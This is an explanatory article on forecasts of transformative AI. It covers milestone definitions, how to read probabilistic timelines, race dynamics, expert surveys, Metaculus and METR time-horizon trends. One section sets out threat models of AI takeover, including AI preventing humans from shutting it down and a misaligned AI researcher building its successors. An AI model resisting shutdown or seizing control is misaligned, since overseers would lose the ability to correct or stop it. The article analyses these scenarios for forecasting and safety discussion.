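# Forecasts of transformative AI, the race between developers, and loss of human control

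## What is being forecast, and what "race" and "loss of control" mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters put its arrival anywhere from 2027 to the second half of the century. A forecast of when AI will reach a given milestone is called a timeline. Many people with short timelines also think that competition makes AI developers less careful, and that humanity could lose control, either to AI systems or to the companies that own them.

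People in this debate often use the same term for different things. Two forecasters who both expect "AGI by 2030" may mean quite different machines, and "loss of control" covers everything from human extinction to officials signing documents they no longer read.

### Transformative AI and AGI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave "transformative AI" two definitions. Holden Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that now calls itself Coefficient Giving, and he wanted a term for AI's effect on the world that left aside whether machines think or feel. His short definition is the one above: AI that brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. His detailed definition counts any of the following as transformative:

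- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition;
- AI that could do, at about the cost of hiring people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-centred technology advanced enough to drive such a transition itself.

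Karnofsky preferred this definition to older terms because an AI could meet it while lacking many human abilities. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone similarly argue in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that phrases like "human-level AI" imply that only human-like or very general systems deserve concern.

In AXRP's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, took "transformative" to mean economic growth ten times faster than today's, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. That is about 32% a year, slightly above the 20–30% that Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* takes from her draft report. She forecast only the date when developers could afford the computation to train a single model that would cause such growth if many copies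 of it ran everywhere.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, roughly as AI that matches people at most cognitive work, but each source sets the threshold differently. A Coefficient Giving report on the speed of AI progress uses the term for AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. The AI company Anthropic prefers "powerful AI", which must match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, as quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Wording alone can move a forecast by decades, even when the events described seem nearly the same. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

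### The milestones in order

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own development. The group has largely stopped using "AGI" as a technical term and instead tracks a sequence of narrower milestones, listed here in the order its forecasters expect them.

1. Automated Coder (AC). In the wording of AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The formal test is that the AI, working without human coders on 5% of the company's computing power, gets as much done as the human coders would without AI.
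2. Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world without AI. Beyond coding, this takes "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.
3. Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR). It surpasses the company's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher.
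4. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The test: given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once.
5. Superintelligence (ASI). It surpasses the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older definition, which Karnofsky quotes, has no such multiple: an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human performance in virtually all domains.

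Part of this order follows from the definitions. A SAR must also qualify as an Automated Coder, so it cannot come earlier, and an AI that equals top experts at nearly everything should equal them at AI research too. Forecasters disagree mainly about the size of the gaps. The step from research skill to general skill is the least certain, and the AI Futures Project calls its own conversion between the two "very rough".

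Transformative AI could arrive at different points on the list. A SAR might bring it about within months, or factories, laws and habits might delay the effects for years after TED-AI exists. It could also come before everything on the list, without general AI, for example through surveillance.

Even a careful forecaster's record can mix forecasts of different milestones. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) lists median AGI forecasts going back to 2018 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project. The November 2020 entry is a forecast of the "point of no return" rather than AGI, and the November 2023 entry is for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs.

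### How to read a forecast

A well-stated timeline is a probability for each date. Suppose that at the start of 2026 someone gives a milestone the following chances (the numbers are invented):

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 14% | 22% |
| 2028 | 11% | 33% |
| 2029 | 9% | 42% |
| 2030 | 7% | 49% |
| 2031 | 6% | 55% |
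| 2032–2040 | 25% | 80% |
| 2041–2100 | 14% | 94% |
| Later or never | 6% | 100% |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, falls early in 2031. A newspaper could report this forecast as "expert predicts 2027", even though the forecaster thinks it 78% likely that 2027 will end without the milestone. The median is later than the mode because the forecast has a long right tail, since the milestone cannot arrive before today but could be delayed by any amount.

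Something similar happened with *AI 2027*, whose title was a most likely year. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the authors tried to give the most likely course on the big points, then filled in details that were each improbable. When the AI Futures Project published a new model in December 2025, the *Guardian* and other papers compared the old most likely year with the new model's median-based dates. As the group complained, this was the wrong comparison, and it made the group's change of mind look larger than it was.

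A median forecast can also move later when the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. If 2026 passes without the milestone in the table, the 8% for that year drops out and the remaining probabilities scale up. This moves the median eight months, from about March to about November 2031. The forecaster has learned only that the milestone didn't arrive in 2026, which they already thought was the most likely outcome for that year.

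Actual forecasts can have very long tails. In December 2025, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. This was his "all-things-considered" view, meaning a forecaster's final judgement after adjusting a model's output by hand. His model's median was late 2030, and he added about a year and a half, mostly to allow for errors he had not found and possible shortages of training data.

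Many forecasts are conditional. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". An unconditional forecast also has to account for the chance of a slowdown and the chance that a SAR arrives despite one. If, to use invented numbers again, the chance of a SAR is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%, then the unconditional probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. The same post urges companies to pause, which is consistent with its forecast. If they did pause and no SAR appeared in 2027, the forecast would be untested, because its condition would not have been met.

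### Time horizon, the ECI and recursive self-improvement

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. It does not measure how long the AI itself runs. The best-known measurements come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and use benchmark tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that AI manages far shorter tasks in messy real work. It is also unclear what horizon a model would need to count as an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt whether any finite horizon would be enough. Earlier that year, Kokotajlo had cut his own requirement from three years to one year because a single new model impressed him.

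The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one score per model. Forecasters use it mostly to measure how many points the best models gain in a month or a year. "Twice as fast" on this index means twice as many points gained per month, which need not mean twice the gain in usefulness.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI speeding up the development of better AI. Some writers use the term for any such speed-up, while others reserve it for when people are no longer involved. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts that RSI has no single starting moment but still finds it useful to refer to a point when it has clearly begun in earnest.

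An intelligence explosion is RSI strong enough that progress keeps accelerating. Whether this happens depends on *b*, the time each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes as a multiple of the time the previous one took. If the first doubling takes a year and *b* is 0.7, the whole series would take 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 years, though some physical limit would end it first. If *b* is 1.2, the doublings take 12 months, then 14.4, then 17.3, and progress slows unless something else, such as more computing power, speeds it up. The model behind *AI 2027* had a *b* of about 0.7. Counting only improvements in research taste, the AI Futures Project's successor model of December 2025 had a *b* of 1.2 in the median case, and successive doublings got faster in 38% of simulations.

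### What makes a race

Race dynamics are the pressure on rivals to trade safety for speed because each fears that another will build transformative AI first. Developers can work fast without this pressure. It arises only when they believe that being first matters a great deal, that caution would slow them down, and that a rival is close. A company whose competitors are three years behind has time for six months of safety testing. If it wrongly believes that they are three weeks behind, it may skip the tests, so what it believes about its lead can matter more than its actual lead.

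"Race" covers contests between companies and contests between states, which can overlap. A tabletop exercise based on the AI 2027 scenario opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder. China has stolen the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and runs its own copy. Years of American spending have produced almost no lead. Its designers' remark that "the AGI race appears to be tightening" describes how close the competitors are. The claim that closeness makes developers careless needs separate evidence. The proposed remedy is usually called pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development by agreement or by rule.

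### Three meanings of "loss of control"

In an AI takeover, AI systems decide what happens in the world against people's will, and people can no longer stop them. Technical safety researchers are usually concerned with this danger. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), for instance, refers to "loss of control of frontier AI systems", meaning that developers no longer control their own models.

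In an AI-enabled power seizure, a person or small group uses an obedient AI to take power illegitimately, and everyone else loses control to them. Better alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) would not prevent this and might make it easier. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a contributor to the scenario, forecasts that power will end up with a few people even if developers align their AI.

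In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step as economies and states stop needing their work and consent, without anyone having to plan it. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, gives a small everyday example in tportal's Croatian-language article *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*. Today someone asks a system to write an email, and tomorrow the system may decide what to write and send based on its own values.

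Any of the three can pass a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. This point may come well before anything visible happens. Zvi distinguishes it from both the time when AIs are plainly in charge and the time when everyone is dead. In November 2026, he thought it unlikely, but a realistic possibility, that humanity would pass it in 2027.

Readers of that month's forecasts disagreed about which meaning applied. Lifland had written that he was very worried humanity "might no longer be in control of our future within 3-12 months". A commentator who goes by janus asked what people mean by this, and suggested it could mean that AI would prevent humans from shutting it down if they tried. The pseudonymous OpenAI employee roon replied that some use the phrase as a euphemism for human extinction, and others for something milder, like gradual disempowerment.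 Neither mentioned a power seizure. The post by Lifland and colleagues suggests that he meant takeover, since the main fear it describes is that a company will use a misaligned SAR to build its successors. The words "our future" also suggest a point of no return more than a visible defeat. This reading is inferred, though, and someone who saw only Lifland's sentence could not have known which meaning he intended.

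### Two hard cases

Suppose a company builds an AI that does all its AI research, and never releases it. The company has a SAR, because that test concerns only what the AI can do inside an AI company. Whether the AI is also a TED-AI doesn't depend on its release, but an AI that excels at AI research and is mediocre at law would not qualify. Under Karnofsky's short definition, the AI is not transformative until the world changes. Under the jobs clause of his detailed definition, a sufficiently able system counts as transformative even if it is never released. Cotra's definition also counts an unreleased model if its wide use *would* transform the economy.

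A company could plausibly keep a powerful AI hidden from the public. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites forecaster Peter Wildeford's observation that AI companies hold internal models stronger than their public ones, and that the recent acceleration appears only when the data include those models. Outsiders might therefore learn of a milestone months late. People could also lose control to a hidden AI, or to its owners, before it had changed economic growth at all. Someone could therefore, without contradiction, expect the point of no return to come early and transformative AI, under the short definition, to come late.

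Suppose AI drafts every budget, court ruling and military order in some country. Officials may overrule it and the off switch works, but nobody has used either power in twenty years. This is not a takeover, because nobody has opposed the AI and failed. People remain in control by janus's shutdown test. Nor is it a power seizure, unless some group is quietly steering the AI.

Whether this is gradual disempowerment depends on why the officials never overrule the AI. They may check each draft and find it good, in which case the AI is an excellent adviser. But their right to overrule it is a formality if they no longer understand enough to judge its drafts, or if they know that the economy would stall without it. Both cases would produce the same record of zero overrulings in twenty years. Telling them apart would require reversing a decision as a trial to see whether the state could carry on,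 or finding people who can still check the AI's work without its help.

Such a state might also have given its power away knowingly. In *AI #196*, Zvi describes a dispute in late November 2026 over "Handoverism", the prospect that people who build very powerful AI will end up handing power to it. Critics accused Anthropic of planning to do this, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded at length. Zvi's view was that the company has no plan. A handover doesn't meet the definition of a takeover because it overrides nobody's will at the start, but it can pass the same point of no return if people later want the power back and cannot get it.

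## What surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms say

When asked for AI timelines in 2026, 22% of a small sample of researchers said AGI already exists, while the median answer from a larger expert panel was 2050. Some of this spread is real disagreement about AI, and the rest comes from whom the pollsters asked and how they worded the question.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that polls people who publish at the main machine learning conferences. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 of them, and 352 replied. Its main question is about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines HLMI as arriving "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

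AI Impacts has kept its questions almost unchanged, so its surveys can at least show which way opinion is moving. In 2022, respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060, assuming that science continues undisrupted. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027. In the next survey, the 50% date was 2042. AI Impacts published that survey in September 2026, but respondents answered it in December 2024, so the newest figure in the series doesn't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

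The median of 2116 for automating every occupation also comes from the 2023 survey, in which AI Impacts asked 774 of the respondents about "full automation of labor". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines this as the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. The median in 2022 was 2164.

The forecasts of 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. Slow adoption by employers and delays by regulators can't explain the 69-year gap, because AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption".

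The most likely explanation for the gap between the HLMI and full-automation dates is that respondents had different things in mind when they answered each question. Before the question about all labour, they estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone considering "every task" in the abstract. The survey can't confirm this, because the two questions also differ in wording. The gap also appeared in 2016, when respondents put full automation of labour 122 years away, far later than their date for HLMI.

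Wording affects the 10% dates much less than the 50% dates. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037, ten years apart. The 10% date for full automation also barely moved between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, while the 50% date varied by decades. The 2047 and 2116 medians therefore deserve little weight as forecasts of a particular year. The shift from 2060 to 2047 to 2042 is better evidence because the wording stayed the same.

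Comparing dates between surveys is harder still because their definitions differ. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used a less demanding definition, which required machines only to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The news outlet Cybernews used an even less demanding one when it polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (in Romanian) reports that Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its training, at least as well as a well-trained person. On that definition, 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median answer therefore falls between 2029 and 2031.

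In the same poll, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% thought AGI already existed or was at most five years away, at least 18% must have held both views. They may expect the breakthrough soon, or they may not have considered the two questions together. With only 103 respondents, the poll is too small to support more detailed conclusions.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

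The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeatedly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute also polls members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical events. Murphy and colleagues found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

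The panel's AGI dates come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must meet two conditions:

- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks;
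- running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%, as did superforecasters. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

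Newspapers tend to drop the "if it did", which makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. Take a forecaster who holds exactly the median views on both questions. Her chance of AGI by a given year is 80% of the conditional figure:

| By the end of | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Her overall chance reaches 50% only in about 2057, if it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065.

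The definition also makes the date later. A system that can't do one of the occupations doesn't count as AGI, however well it does at the others. Neither does a system that a company keeps for its own use, or one that costs six times as much as a person. Half of the panel also has to agree that AGI has arrived, and experts who have spent years doubting that it was near may be slow to do so.

Asking about the panel's future opinion has led to a reporting error before. In an earlier wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description at the end of 2030. It then reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of her colleagues to call it slow, would have to answer 25% for slow progress even though she thinks it has no chance.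 *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) points out this error and also argues that even the "slow" scenario was very fast. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute corrected its description of the question but maintained that its main findings still held. The AGI question of 2026 avoids this mistake by asking for an actual probability, though the answers are still forecasts of what experts will say.

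The same wave included a question closer to transformative AI. The institute asked experts where AI will stand in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. On average, they gave a 35% chance to level 8, a "technology of the century" like electricity; 24% to level 9, a "technology of the millennium" like agriculture; and 11% to level 10, which is comparable to the rise of humans. Levels 9 and 10 together make a 35% chance of an effect at least as large as agriculture's by 2040, compared with roughly 20% for AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is a mean and the second is the product of two medians. But it suggests that many panelists think AI could transform the world before it passes the institute's test for AGI, or without ever passing it.

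### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit a forecast and change it at any time, so it reacts to news much faster than a survey. It has two long-running questions about general AI. A user named Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the easier test, which includes passing a Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that the system is human), a school mathematics exam and an old Atari game. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has a harder test, which adds robotics: the system has to be able to assemble a model car from instructions. Nearly 2,000 people have forecast each one. Their medians moved as follows:

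| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between July and October 2026, the median moved earlier by almost a year for the easier test and almost two years for the harder one. But the October 2026 median for the first general AI was still later than the February 2025 median, which was April 2030. Forecasters spent much of 2025 moving the date three years later and most of 2026 reversing that change. The range containing the middle half of the probability also narrowed, from between October 2026 and April 2038 in the February 2025 forecast to between March 2028 and October 2036 in the October 2026 forecast.

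The forecasts are not fully consistent. Forecasters expect the first superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI. Medians don't strictly add up this way, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question. But the likely reason for the mismatch is that the harder test, for general AI, includes a model car task that requires a capable robot, and a superintelligence that runs entirely on computers could exist before such a robot does.

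### Dates from people who build or fund AI

Company leaders give earlier dates than either the surveys or the panel. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set itself the target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because a company can reasonably aim for a date it expects to miss. OpenAI also sells AI and needs investors, who have more reason to fund its research if they expect it to be automated soon.

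Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave probabilities rather than a target date. The Decoder, in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (May 2026), reports that he put the chance of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. That leaves about 40% for later or never, uncertainty that a target date doesn't show. Anthropic, like OpenAI, raises money on this prospect. It also campaigns for rules on frontier AI, which look more urgent if timelines are short. Both give Clark an interest in early dates, but that doesn't mean he is wrong or insincere.

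Investors have a similar stake. Nathan Benaich, whose firm Air Street Capital invests in technology companies, ended his *State of AI Report* of October 2026 with the prediction "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) objects in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich never defined AGI, so nobody will be able to tell whether he was right. Benaich does grade his own predictions each year, and for the previous ten he counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

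A reader commenting on Benjamin Todd's March 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that the dates AI company heads predict for AGI deserve no more attention than tobacco executives' views on the safety of tobacco. Company heads have an obvious motive to exaggerate, and their record of past predictions can show how much they do.

### Who answers, and how accurate they have been

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) later compared predictions from the main groups of forecasters, himself included, with 18 months of actual progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had been furthest off, expecting too little progress. AI experts did better but also underestimated the pace. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and eighteen.

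AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, gives company leaders a much worse record than Todd does. By September 2026 it had settled five prominent predictions and counted four as misses. Three came from company heads: Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code. Both assessments can be right, because the Ledger counts an event that arrives eight months late as a miss and Todd counts it as a near-hit. The Ledger also picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Five cases, one of them about radiologists, are weak evidence about company leaders in general.

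The evidence that experts have underestimated AI is stronger because it comes from forecasts they made in advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The experts gave an 8.6% chance to the gold-medal performance that AI achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3% (FRI, 2025). FRI concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that the median expert on its newer panel was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

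When the panel's AGI survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon on METR's tests at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

In August and September 2025 the median expert on the panel gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Inc. Russia reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, which he had produced with Claude, the company's AI model. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology completed independent technical checks within a week. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, has not yet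 recognised the proof. If the proof holds, the forecast event happened 14 years before the panel's deadline. That wouldn't make the 60% wrong, but few of the experts who gave that answer can have expected a solution so soon.

Not every group has underestimated the pace of AI progress. The AI Futures Project reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that people who took its survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, though they expected too little revenue growth and too much public attention to AI. These people chose to take a survey by a group known for short timelines, so they probably follow AI more closely than the average expert on a panel.

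Forecasts of AGI itself have sometimes been too early rather than too late. The Decoder once reported a Metaculus median of January 2026 for weakly general AI, and no such system had arrived by the end of that month. A median date should be too early half the time, so this isn't a serious failure. But if forecasters had underestimated all AI progress as much as they underestimated test scores, the system should have arrived well before 2026. Developers work hard to raise benchmark scores, whereas a system meets a definition of AGI with several conditions only when it meets the last of them. The panel's record is a good reason to expect AGI, as the institute defines it, somewhat before 2050, but its errors on benchmarks don't show how much before.

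The choice of respondents can also shift the forecast date. Müller and Bostrom (2025) polled experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, and the experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040–2050. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and this group was also the most likely to reply. Only 29 were among the hundred most cited AI researchers. People who attend an AGI conference presumably think that AGI is feasible.

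AI Impacts reduces this problem by inviting everyone who published at the chosen conferences, and it found that most groups replied at similar rates. It can't know whether people who worry about AI were more willing to answer. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed a different mix of experts. Of its 277 panelists, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks. This mix may help explain why AI Impacts' respondents gave earlier dates than the FRI's, even though AI Impacts' "every task" covers physical work, which the FRI's definition leaves out. Economists may know more than programmers about why new technology takes decades to spread, but they are probably less well placed to judge what the next model will be able to do.

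None of these polls shows how researchers reacted to METR's report of 5 November 2026, which estimated that AI development at Anthropic was going about twice as fast as in earlier years. The Metaculus medians are ten days older than the report. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covered a "new survey" on 7 November, but this appears to be the Cybernews poll from early October. The Forecasting Research Institute's next wave after the AGI questions, published as *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, dealt with harms.

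Several well-known people have moved to earlier dates since then. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In late November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes her alongside a similar warning from Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, but adds that most people even in AI safety think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. People whose views stayed the same have little reason to post about it, so those who announce new forecasts are not a random sample. Measuring how far researchers as a whole have moved would require asking the same panel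 the same question again.

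## Forecasts built on trends in AI capability

Forecasters can also estimate a date from measurements. They pick a measure that rises as AI improves, decide what level would mark the milestone, and extend the trend to that level. Setting the level still takes judgement, because nobody has seen an Automated Coder or a transformative AI.

### Biological anchors

The earliest forecasts of this kind estimated when computers would match the computing power of the human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second a brain performs, and in 1988 predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method around 2000 and predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s.

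In her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually known as "biological anchors", Cotra estimated the computation needed to *train* a model comparable to a brain, rather than to run one, which takes far less. She compared this with the computation a developer could afford in each future year. The requirement falls as researchers find better algorithms, and the affordable amount rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Her method forecasts the first year in which a developer could afford to train a transformative model. Her median was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's summary of the report.

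The same calculation is easier to follow if the requirement stays fixed and better algorithms count as extra computation, giving a combined quantity called effective compute. A developer who uses ten times as many operations in training, with algorithms that are three times as efficient, has thirty times the effective compute. Suppose a transformative model needs 10,000 times the effective compute of today's best model (an invented figure). Developers would reach that level in four years if effective compute grew tenfold a year, and in a little over eight if it grew threefold.

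The researcher Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE model set the requirement as Cotra did, but also account for AI's help with AI research. Davidson's original settings gave AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and according to the AI Futures Project, newer data move his model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034.

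Better growth figures alone therefore moved Davidson's date by about ten years. The estimate of the computation required is harder to correct, because no measurement shows whether training a machine takes as much as the comparison with a brain implies. The AI Futures Project thinks benchmark results are now better evidence of how far AI has to go, and it has relied most on METR's benchmark.

### How METR measures a time horizon

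METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model. Models nearly always succeed at tasks that take a person a minute and nearly always fail at the longest ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, the curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

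Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has an *h* of 16 hours and, for simplicity, a *k* of 1, its chance of success is 50% on a 16-hour task, 80% on a 4-hour task and 20% on a 64-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 4 hours.

METR repeats this for models released in different years and plots each model's time horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height. The points lie close to a straight line, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time. For the whole period since 2019, it is around 200 days. In January 2026, METR estimated that it was 89 days for models released since 2024.

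The measurements have become much less precise as the models have improved. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revisits her forecast of 14 January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she chose a median of 24 because recent progress looked faster. By early March, METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

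The interval is so wide because the model could do nearly everything in the test. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of these it guessed the human time instead of measuring it. The two ends of the interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at four months per doubling, so forecasters who start from this model can disagree by a year about the starting point alone. Cotra still concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. In May 2026, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the longest that METR's current tasks can measure.

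Kokotajlo had other worries about the method in December 2025, though he guessed that they did not make a big difference. The people who did the longer tasks tended to be more skilled, so an hour on a long task may represent more work than an hour on a short one. Also, if a model improves only on shorter tasks, the fitted curve may become steeper and cross 50% earlier, giving the better model a shorter horizon. He was more concerned about cost, because longer tasks are much more expensive to build and to time. He feared that METR would have to give up by 2027, just when it mattered most whether horizons were still growing steadily.

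Even a perfect measurement would apply only to the kind of task tested. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering), 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. Its author had expected a ratio of about four. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, horizons are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Naam argues that the gap between METR's suite and real work is much larger and growing, and puts 80% horizons on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI.

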